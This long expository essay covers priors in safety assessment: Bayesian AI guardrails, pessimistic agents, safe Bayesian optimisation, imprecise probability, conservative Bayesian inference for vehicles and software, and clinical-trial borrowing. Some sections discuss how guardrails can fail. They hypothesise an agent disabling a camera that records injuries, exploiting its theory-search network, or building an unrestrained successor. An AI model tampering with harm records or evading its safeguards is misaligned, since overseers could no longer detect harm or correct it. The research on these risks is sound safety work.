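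A developer who overestimates the weight of the true theory loses the guarantee. Suppose the developer sets α to 5 in 100 million, thinking the weight is one in a million, when it is actually one in ten million. The guarantee could then fail with probability 50%, and at a weight of one in 100 million the theorem provides no guarantee. Adding more theories makes the list more likely to include the true one, but the weights must still add up to one, so a typical theory gets less weight and α has to be smaller.

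The guardrail also has to find the improbable theories. A theory with posterior probability 5 in 100 million would turn up about once in 20 million random draws from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the list is much harder than approximating the posterior, and they suggest training a neural network to search for cautious theories. They leave open how to correct for that network's errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

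### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features, but not the list that determines which features add to the reward. Random noise also makes the reward vary from one pull to the next. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

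They ran 10,000 episodes and varied both α and the highest acceptable probability of an explosion on one pull. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but when the limit was 10% per pull, the highest values of α caused so many early explosions that the reward fell.

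A second guardrail, which used the posterior predictive probability, had no explosions when the limit was strict. For intermediate values of α, the two guardrails performed similarly. A third guardrail used the true probabilities and still had many explosions at the 10% limit, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk below 5% over 25 pulls would require a limit of about 0.2% per pull.

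The agent started with equal belief in each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists, so for δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. When α was large, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true risk of 50%, so the overall rate of overestimation would be a poor measure of safety.

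The simulation drew each hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The true theory was always included and its weight was known, so the experiment measures what the agent loses by being cautious but does not test what happens when the prior is wrong. A correct prior also gives an advantage to the guardrail based on the average, because that guardrail's forecasts are then calibrated.

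### Harm and recorded harm

Data cannot separate theories that predict the same observations. Suppose one theory's harm variable means that harm has occurred, while another's means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording process works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so their odds never change. The same is true of Gelada and Buckman's two functions that fit the same data. If the prior favours the second theory by 999 to 1, the posterior still does after a million correct records. If the agent then considers disabling a camera that records injuries, the first theory gives a 95% probability of harm and the second gives zero. The average weighted by the posterior is about 0.1%, so a guardrail that uses it would probably allow the action.

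A failure of the recording process would make this worse. If someone is hurt and the record shows no injury, the theory about recorded harm gave that record a higher probability than the correct theory did. If those probabilities were 99% and 1%, for example, the odds would move by a further factor of 99 towards the wrong theory.

The list of plausible theories offers some protection. Bengio and colleagues show that as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay on the list until the first recording failure approaches one. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it. But someone has to include a theory with that property and give it enough prior weight, because correct records will never increase its odds against the other theory.

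### Pessimistic agents

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) made an agent cautious by using theories that data cannot distinguish. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe.

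If a catastrophe has never happened, then for the true model of the world there is a second model that makes identical predictions until the catastrophe and predicts zero reward forever after it. Past data cannot lower the second model's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the second model among the agent's models, any plan that causes the catastrophe has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The designers do not have to define the catastrophe, though a computer must be able to recognise it within certain limits on time and memory.

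Write w for the prior weight of the true model and c for the second model's weight as a fraction of w. The chance that the agent ever causes the catastrophe before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, the models must cover more than 99.999999995% of the posterior to keep this chance below 5%. The agent's performance still eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. But the theorem gives no timescale for this, and the agent is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models.

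Cohen and Hutter argue that the factor w is "less of a bother than it appears". The mentor could act first for a long time, and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its prior, which would put much more weight on the true model. This would reduce the weight on models that wrongly predict the results of the mentor's actions, but not on models that differ from the truth only in situations the mentor avoids. It also cannot help if the true model started with no weight.

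A later design removes w from the safety guarantee. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does, provided that

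L ≥ 2^(K + C)

C is a constant that does not depend on the event. The prior covers all computable environments and gives less weight to those that take longer programs to describe. The safety proof does not use the true environment's weight, which matters instead for how useful the agent is. The expected number of steps on which low expected reward triggers a mentor is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

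where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. Even if C were zero, a 30-bit event would require L to be about a billion. With γ = 0.99 and w equal to one in a million, the limit is then more than a trillion steps. The actual number could be far lower, but Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested the agent, which no computer can run exactly. It also avoids beneficial novelties, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

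### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers already use a related method, safe Bayesian optimisation, on physical machines. Suppose they want to tune a robot's controller, and a bad setting could break the robot. An unknown function gives the performance of each setting, and a setting is safe if its performance is above a threshold. The method starts from a setting known to be safe, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and tries only settings that it can certify as safe. Researchers have used the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt (2015), and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation.

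For each setting x, the Gaussian process gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x). SafeOpt calculates a lower bound on performance,

m(x) − (B + noise term) × s(x)

and combines it with a limit on the function's slope to decide which nearby settings are safe. The noise term depends on the data and the chosen failure probability. B is an assumed upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of complexity that depends on the kernel. With many common kernels, functions that fluctuate rapidly have a large norm. The guarantee treats the function as fixed, not as a random draw from the Gaussian process, and assumes that its norm is at most B.

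For example, let the mean be 5, the standard deviation 0.5, the noise term 1 and the safety threshold 1. If B is 2.5, the lower bound is 3.25 and the setting counts as safe. If B is 10, the lower bound from the same data is −0.5 and the algorithm will not try the setting.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found no implementation that used a valid bound. Researchers had usually replaced the whole multiplier, B plus the noise term, with a constant such as 2 or 3. To test the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. In the table, final performance is the margin above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the largest possible margin.

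| Version | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| B = 2.5, too low | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30% | 82% |
| B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68% | 77% |
| Slope limit only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

With a guess of B = 2.5, the algorithm tried an unsafe setting in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, although the chosen failure probability was 1%. The average over all 100 functions was just below 1%, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, which matters to an engineer tuning a single machine. High guesses for B avoided unsafe trials but often prevented any exploration. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs never began exploring.

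A correct B does not help if the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues also found unsafe trials when the Gaussian process assumed that performance varied over distances four times longer than it really did.

They argue that engineers cannot reliably derive B from what they know about a machine. Their alternative uses only limits on the slope and the measurement error. Suppose a trial gives a performance of 5, the error is at most 0.5, the slope is at most 2 per unit and the safety threshold is 1. Performance at the tested setting is then at least 4.5, so every setting within 1.75 units of it is safe. The method still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, but a bad prior can no longer make an unsafe setting count as safe.

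In the table, this method had no unsafe trials and the best final performance. But the researchers calculated the slope limit from the true functions and added 10%, so they tested the method only with a correct limit. If the true slope in the example were 4 per unit, performance could fall to −2.5 at the edge of the supposedly safe region. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a September 2026 review, notes that finding a slope limit in practice is not trivial either. Still, a slope is easier to relate to physical knowledge, since an engineer may know how quickly a motor's response can change.

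### Estimating the complexity bound from data

Other researchers have tried to learn B from the trials. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that fit the observations and set B near the top of the range of those functions' norms. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, well within the guaranteed error rate. They also improved a real pendulum's controller over 30 trials without a safety violation.

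The guarantee holds only if the real function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on the function, and point out that assuming a value for B also restricts which functions are possible. The engineer no longer has to guess B before the first trial, but now has to choose how to generate the random functions.

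A successor, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), does not use B. Its method generates random functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as limits. Engineers can include functions with sudden jumps, which the usual smoothness assumptions handle badly. The researchers again tuned a real pendulum without a violation, but they state that the guarantee depends on how the user models the random functions. If the model never generates a function with a sudden drop in performance, the limits may not allow for one.

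Many functions pass through any finite set of measurements, and the least complex of them has a norm no larger than the true one, so data alone give only a lower bound on the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) estimates the true norm from how this bound grows as the measurements become denser. The method needs noise-free measurements at points where measuring is already safe. Those conditions can hold when engineers are approximating a controller they already have, but not when a trial could break the robot.

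### Whether anyone can check the assumption

The general defence of priors also applies to these guarantees, since every method needs assumptions and stated ones can be challenged. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which assumes a known value for B, argues that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that keeping many theories that fit the data avoids the overconfidence of relying on one. Researchers have also replaced or weakened some of the stated assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues replaced the norm with a slope, and Ebtekar and Cohen removed the weight of the truth from their safety bound. A developer can lower α or add a missing theory, and an auditor can check whether the list includes a theory for each known hazard.

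Critics can reply that a developer can look up the prior weight of any theory on the list, but can't check the condition on α without knowing which theory is true. Choosing a very small α to be safe soon becomes impractical. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and for δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. If the true theory is not on the list, no value of α gives a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list the need for a single theory that correctly describes everything as an open problem, and they hope to use partial explanations of what could go wrong instead.

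If every theory on the list predicts badly, the developer knows that something is missing. But good forecasts don't show that the list includes the truth, because theories can make the same predictions about everything observed so far and still make different predictions about an action that nobody has tried.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe training a system to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm by underestimating danger in a coordinated way. Their theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by the true probabilities. They accept that a bad prior or too little data can make the posterior wrong, and they leave open whether it would reflect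 the relevant hazards. The proof therefore does not require the prior to give the truth a minimum weight, but it also does not limit the true probability of harm.

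## Sets of priors and worst-case conclusions

Statisticians and safety assessors can collect all the priors that an assessor could defend, update each one with the same data, and report the range of conclusions. A guardrail works similarly if it blocks an action whenever any plausible theory predicts too much harm, rather than relying on a single forecast.

### Lower and upper posterior probabilities

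For a claim A and data D, the lower posterior probability is the smallest value of P(A | D) that any prior in the set gives, and the upper posterior probability is the largest. With the three priors used earlier, a protection system that had met 1,000 demands without a failure had a 50%, 71% or 92% chance of surviving another 1,000. If those are the only defensible priors, the lower probability is 50% and the upper is 92%. Adding mixtures of the three would not widen the range, because a mixture's posterior probability always lies between those of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each prior is one member's opinion.

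James Berger and other statisticians studied sets built around a single prior. The analyst starts with a base prior π₀ and allows a small fraction c of it to be wrong in any way at all:

prior = (1 − c) × π₀ + c × (any distribution)

This is called ε-contamination, after the usual symbol for the fraction. As c goes to zero, the range shrinks to the ordinary Bayesian answer. To find the lower probability of a claim, the analyst puts all the contamination on the value that best explains the data among those that contradict the claim.

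For the claim that the protection system's failure probability p is at most 0.003, with c set to 1%, the uniform base prior gives an ordinary posterior probability of 95% and a range from 63% to 99.6%. With Beta(1, 9999) as the base, the range is 99.9% to 100%. The uniform prior gave a test without failures a probability of only 0.1%. A system with p just above 0.003 passes that test 5% of the time, so even a 1% weight on such systems has a large effect. Beta(1, 9999) gave the same result a probability of 91%, so a small contamination has little effect. The range is narrow because this prior predicted the test result well, which doesn't show that the prior is justified.

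### Imprecise probability and dilation

Berger uses sets of priors to check an answer, while Peter Walley's 1991 book uses them to describe belief itself. In Walley's view, a person with little evidence about an event should have a lower and an upper probability for it instead of a single one. The lower probability is the highest price the person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell that bet. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. The two probabilities distinguish someone who knows that a coin is fair from someone who knows nothing about it, which a single probability of 50% can't do.

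The best-known objection is dilation, in which learning something makes the interval wider whatever the person learns. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates it with two coins. Suppose one is fair and the other has an unknown chance h of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1. Let M be the event that they land the same way. Before either coin lands,

P(M) = ½ × h + ½ × (1 − h) = ½

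for every h, so the lower and upper probabilities are both exactly ½. Now the fair coin lands heads. M will happen only if the other coin also lands heads, which has probability h, so the interval becomes 0 to 1. If the fair coin had landed tails, the probability would be 1 − h and the interval would again be 0 to 1. A person who bets by the lower probability would pay up to 50 cents for a one-dollar bet on M before the flip and nothing afterwards. Such a person might even pay to avoid seeing the result.

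*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that dilation depends on the rule used to update the set. The coin example applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Dempster's rule is an alternative that can avoid dilation. Suppose we know nothing about which of two fighters will win, and someone tells us that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the first fighter won. Dempster's rule leaves the chance of heads at 50%, but it also narrows the first fighter's chance of winning from anywhere between 0% and 100% to exactly 50%. It would do the same if we had heard that the coin landed heads if and only if the first fighter lost. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as a reason to study rules that narrow the interval, but in the fight example no evidence supports the extra precision.

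Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider changing the updating rule and also restricting which sets count as reasonable. If h had to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the interval for M would widen only to that range. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* instead gives different degrees of confidence to the members of the set. A third reply is to accept dilation. The original ½ came from the fairness of the first coin and contained no information about the second. Once the first coin has landed, M depends only on the second coin, about which we know nothing. This reply seems right for the coins, but an assessor who accepts it and relies on lower probabilities also has to accept that harmless evidence can sometimes reduce the confidence they can claim.

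A set of priors can also be too large for an assessor to learn from data, a problem known as belief inertia. If the set contains every possible prior for p, it includes one that puts all its probability on p = 0.5. That prior stays the same after 1,000 demands without a failure, so the upper probability of failure on the next demand never falls. An assessor therefore has to exclude some priors and justify excluding them.

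### The brittleness theorem

Restricting the set to close neighbours of one model may not be enough. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) considered all Bayesian models within a given distance of the process generating the data. One of their measures of distance is total variation, the largest difference between two models' probabilities for the same event. They proved that, however small the distance, some of these models can still make the largest possible prediction error after any number of observations measured at finite precision.

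For example, suppose an instrument takes 100 readings, each with 1,000 possible values, and every model under consideration gives each possible sequence of readings a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰. After seeing the readings, someone sets the probability of the observed sequence to zero in every model except the most pessimistic one. Each altered model differs from its original by only about 10⁻³⁰⁰ in total variation, so no experiment could tell them apart. But Bayes' rule now puts all the posterior probability on the pessimistic model. Leaving only the most optimistic model unchanged would produce the opposite conclusion.

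The theorem is about the worst model in the neighbourhood, so it does not imply that a typical Bayesian model gives bad answers. In the toy example, nobody could have chosen the harmful alteration before seeing the data. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) also finds that Bayesian conclusions withstand small errors in the model if an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, or if the analyst is unsure of only finitely many features of the data's distribution. The first condition holds for the protection system, which either works or fails on each demand. If p is 0.001, the model gives 1,000 successes in a row a probability of 37%, and any model within 0.01 of it in total variation gives them at least 36%.

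The result means that, for continuous measurements, closeness in total variation is too weak a restriction. Owhadi and colleagues compare this problem to solving differential equations numerically, where a method can give nonsense unless it meets a stability condition, and ask whether Bayesian inference lacks a similar condition. They also describe learning and robustness as antagonistic. A model learns from data by assigning it very different probabilities under different hypotheses, and small errors in those probabilities can then change the conclusion.

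### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) defines the set of priors by what an assessor can justify. Researchers at City, University of London, and elsewhere have developed it since about 2011, mainly for safety-critical software. The assessor makes one or two statements about the failure probability, and the method finds the worst conclusion that follows from any prior consistent with those statements.

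Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that p is at most ε, and says no more:

P(p ≤ ε) = θ

In this section, θ stands for that confidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call ε an engineering goal, a level that the developers are likely to have reached when asked for something less demanding. Let b be the less demanding bound that the regulator requires. The system then completes n demands without a failure, which has likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ. Let W be the integral of this likelihood over the part of the prior at or below b, and V its integral over the part above b. The posterior confidence that p ≤ b is

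W / (W + V)

The worst prior makes W as small and V as large as possible.

1. A probability of θ lies at or below ε. It adds least to W if it all sits at ε, where a system is least likely to pass the test. This contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ.
2. The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and b would add to W, so the worst prior puts it all above b.
3. Above b, the systems most likely to pass are those just over the bound. V is therefore at most (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ.

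The worst-case confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Priors can come arbitrarily close to this value, but none reaches it exactly, because probability placed at b itself would count as meeting the bound. The next table compares the worst-case confidence for ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001 with the posterior probability under a uniform prior.

| Demands without failure | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 | Uniform prior |
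|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.711 | 0.215 | 0.633 |
| 3,000 | 0.993 | 0.937 | 0.623 | 0.950 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The assessor with θ = 0.9 needs about 830 demands to reach 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 for a classical confidence bound. Most of the reduction comes from the 90% belief held before the test, so a regulator has to ask for the evidence behind it. For any bound below ε, the worst-case confidence stays at zero no matter how many tests the system passes, because the assessor has given no reason to think the system is better than its engineering goal.

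Salako and Muhammad distinguish this kind of conservatism from robustness. With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 demands, the posterior confidence ranges from 0.957 to 1 over the priors that fit the assessor's statement. In a robust analysis, the assessor checks whether the gap between those figures is small enough to ignore, whereas in a conservative one the assessor checks only whether the lower figure is acceptable. If the range had been 0.90 to 0.91, the conclusion would have been robust, but a regulator who required 95% confidence would still have refused approval.

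They also measured how much testing an assessor can save by assuming a complete prior. In their example, one assessor uses the uniform prior, and another accepts only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of p: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. To claim a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed, the first assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure and the second needs 46,861. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The smaller figures depend on the shape of the uniform prior within those ranges, and an assessor may have no evidence for that shape.

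### Test miles for autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied CBI to autonomous vehicles and compared it with a widely cited RAND Corporation study. RAND used classical confidence bounds and took human drivers' 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its standard. It calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe.

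For CBI, Zhao and colleagues assumed that the developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower than the human one. An assessor with 90% confidence that they had succeeded would need only 69 million miles. An assessor with 10% confidence would need 476 million. Solving the CBI formula for n gives

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

so CBI requires fewer miles than the RAND method only if θ is above about 49%. At θ = 95% it requires no miles at all.

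Zhao and colleagues suggest that high confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. The assessor would look at how many similarly verified systems had turned out to have no dangerous faults. But they acknowledge that it is still unclear how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) cites research suggesting that the safety monitors in such vehicles are far from perfect.

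Fatal crashes change the calculation. The table gives the total miles needed for 95% confidence in two other bounds after some deaths have occurred.

| Prior | 43 deaths, bound of 8.72 per billion miles | One death, bound of 4.12 per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.4 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys | 6.3 billion | 0.95 billion |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 79 billion | 3.9 billion |

Zhao and colleagues also list a classical figure of 4.97 billion miles for the first case. That figure is not comparable with the others, because 43 deaths in that distance is a rate of 8.65 per billion miles, which leaves almost no margin for chance variation.

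The CBI figures are so high because the worst prior changes once someone has died. The assessor is 90% confident that the rate is below the goal, but that range includes rates so low that even one death would be extraordinary. The worst prior puts the whole 90% on those very low rates, so each death counts heavily against the belief that the developers reached their goal. To limit this effect, Zhao and colleagues assumed that no vehicle could have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or engine can always fail. Raising that floor to 10⁻¹² would reduce the driving required after one death from 3.9 to 2.2 billion miles. Without a floor, a single death would reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later driving could restore it.

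The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is just under the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, about four times the 69 million and a little over half of the 476 million. But all three thresholds assume that no death counts against the vehicle. After one death, an assessor with a uniform prior would need about 435 million miles to support the human rate, and the CBI assessor with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.6 billion. The calculations also assume that the vehicle and its driving conditions stayed the same throughout. The human rate covers all kinds of roads, while Waymo's vehicles drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

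The prior matters much less for common crashes. Waymo calculates that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes in five metropolitan areas than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies that its vehicles had about 185 injury crashes. With that many crashes, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give rates that differ by about 0.3%, and the comparison with human drivers depends much more on whether the human benchmark is fair.

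Zhao and colleagues also considered a vehicle that moves to a new city or receives new software. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor has confidence φ that it is at least as safe in city B. If φ is 1, the vehicle needs no further miles to show with 95% confidence that it meets the human fatality rate in B. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 0.8, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed to assess the vehicle from scratch, because that assessment assumes 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the engineering goal in B.

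When φ is below 1, a very long safe record in A can even increase the miles needed in B. The record raises the probability that the vehicle is exceptionally safe in A, including the probability that it is exceptionally safe in A but not in B. As with dilation, favorable evidence about A can then reduce the confidence an assessor can claim about B.

### Worst cases for different claims

A prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad describe CBI's conservatism as relative because the worst prior depends on the claim, the data, the assessor's beliefs and the statistical model. An assessor therefore can't use one pessimistic prior for every assessment.

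Suppose the protection system has completed only 100 demands without a failure, with θ still 0.9 and ε still 0.0001. The worst prior for the claim that p is at most 0.001 puts the doubtful 10% just above 0.001, while the worst prior for the expected value of p puts it at about 0.0105. A system with p near 0.0105 would still have a fair chance of passing 100 demands but would fail often in service.

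| | Confidence that p ≤ 0.001 | Expected value of p |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful 10% just above 0.001 | 0.908 | 0.00018 |
| Doubtful 10% at 0.0105 | 0.962 | 0.00049 |

Passing the test increases confidence in the bound by more under the second prior, even though that prior looks more pessimistic, because the much worse systems it includes are more likely to fail. An assessor who used the second prior for a 95% requirement would approve the system, although the true worst case is 91%. Using the first prior to calculate the expected value would understate the worst case by a factor of 2.7. Zhao and colleagues show the same mistake in both directions for autonomous vehicles.

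### Using an older product's record

An assessor may be certain that a new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. Even then, using the older system's failure record as the prior for the new one, though seemingly cautious, can give optimistic predictions once the new system has passed some tests, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

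Suppose the old system's failure probability is either 0.01 or 0.0001, with equal probability. The new system's is 0.001 in the bad case and unchanged in the good case. Before testing, its expected failure probability is 0.00055, compared with 0.00505 for the old one. It then completes 1,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who used the old system's distribution as the prior would now expect a failure probability of 0.00010, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost never pass. With the correct prior, the expected value is 0.00036. In the bad case, the improvement replaced a system that testing would have exposed with one that often passes.

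Littlewood and colleagues calculated the worst case when the old system's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The next table compares their results with those obtained by using the old system's distribution as the prior.

| Demands without failure | Expected p, old distribution as prior | Expected p, worst case |
|---|---|---|
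| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 | 0.000026 |

The shortcut is harmless at first but gives a figure about three times too low after 100,000 demands. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the worst-case figure after 100,000 demands is about 0.00011, and further testing can't reduce it below about 0.00009.

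The exact form of the improvement claim also matters. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor introduces no new faults, the new system can fail only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so it is no worse whatever the old failure probability was. A better development process gives weaker support because it makes new systems more reliable in general, but a particular new system could still be worse than an unusually good old one.

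### Varying conditions and dependent trials

CBI allows for many priors, but the calculations so far have used a single model of how failures occur. Popov, who works at the same research centre as several of CBI's developers, objects to giving a vehicle one accident rate for all miles. Motorways in light traffic and city streets in the rain have different risks, and the mix of conditions can change. Popov's alternative gives each condition its own accident rate and treats how often each condition occurs as unknown too.

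In one of Popov's examples, a fleet drives 500 miles in five conditions without an accident, yet the expected accident rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile. The rate rises because the most dangerous condition has an expected share of 10% under the prior, but the fleet drives 127 of its miles there, which raises that condition's expected share of future driving to 23%. The table gives the confidence that the overall rate is below each of two limits.

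| Limit on accidents per mile | Before driving | One rate, ordinary Bayes | One rate, CBI | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.003 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Popov concludes that CBI does not guarantee a conservative answer, but the margin in the table is too large. To get 0.93, Popov put all of the 82% belief at a rate of 0.001, although the prior assigns only a 3% probability to rates that low. If the assessor states only that the rate is below 0.003 with 82% confidence, the worst-case confidence in that limit stays at 0.82 after the 500 miles. This is still above 0.76, so the objection holds in a weaker form.

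The rise in the expected rate also depends on treating the test routes as a sample of future driving. If the fleet deliberately sought dangerous conditions and the future mix stays as originally expected, the same data reduce the expected rate to about 0.0020. The opposite case is more worrying, because a developer could drive many easy miles and report a low overall rate. Accident rates can also differ between places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four areas combined, but a higher rate in Austin.

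Estimating a separate rate for each condition requires more priors and leaves less data for each rate. Popov assumes that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others and acknowledges that this may be hard to justify, since one software fault can cause accidents in several conditions. A single-rate model instead treats every mile as equally informative about all conditions.

The CBI formula also assumes that the outcome of one demand does not affect the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accepts that this can be reasonable when demands are rare and the system in effect resets between them. For assessors who doubt the assumption, the paper extends CBI to outcomes that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly affect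 the results.

For example, suppose each failure of the protection system has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Failures then come in clusters of about ten, and at the same overall failure rate, clusters are only a tenth as frequent as independent failures would be. A run of 1,000 successes is therefore about as informative as 100 independent ones. For the assessor with θ = 0.9, the worst-case confidence that p is at most 0.001 falls from 95.7% to 90.8%, and reaching 95% takes about 8,300 demands instead of 830.

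## Priors built from earlier evidence and conflict with new data

Worst-case methods still start from a belief that someone has to justify, such as 90% confidence that a system's developers reached their goal. The best support is often data from earlier work. A manufacturer may have tested a previous shutdown system, and a drug company usually has results from earlier trials. Including such results in the prior for a new study is called borrowing. It can make a small study conclusive, but it misleads if the old cases differ from the new ones.

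### How many cases a prior is worth

Suppose a protection system of the same design failed once in 10,000 earlier demands. If we start from a beta prior with a and b close to zero and update it on that record, we get Beta(1, 9999), the confident prior of the earlier examples. The sum a + b is the prior's effective sample size, the number of observations it is equivalent to. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) uses the same measure for patients who either respond to a drug or do not.

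For a treatment effect measured on a scale, let σ be the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A trial that divides N patients equally between drug and placebo estimates the effect with variance 4σ²/N. A normal prior with standard deviation s is therefore worth

4σ²/s² patients

With σ = 10 and s = 1, the effective sample size is 400 patients. For more complicated priors, effective sample size has several definitions, which can disagree. Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, describe an example with a heavy-tailed Student-t prior. As the tails became lighter, the effective sample size fell under one method and rose under another.

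If there is no suitable record, an analyst can base the prior on expert judgment, a process called elicitation. The analyst usually asks for a few percentiles and fits a distribution to the answers. Suppose an engineer thinks a system's failure probability is as likely to be above one in 10,000 as below it, and gives a 5% chance that it exceeds 4.3 in 10,000. Beta(1, 6931) fits both answers, which gives them the same weight as about 6,900 test demands. The engineer may not have intended that, and the analyst should ask whether the experience behind the answers justifies that much weight.

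Experts can also judge how relevant existing data are. In ODYSSEY, a trial of an HIV treatment for children, 13 experienced paediatricians helped set the weight of the borrowed data in advance.

### The FDA's draft guidance

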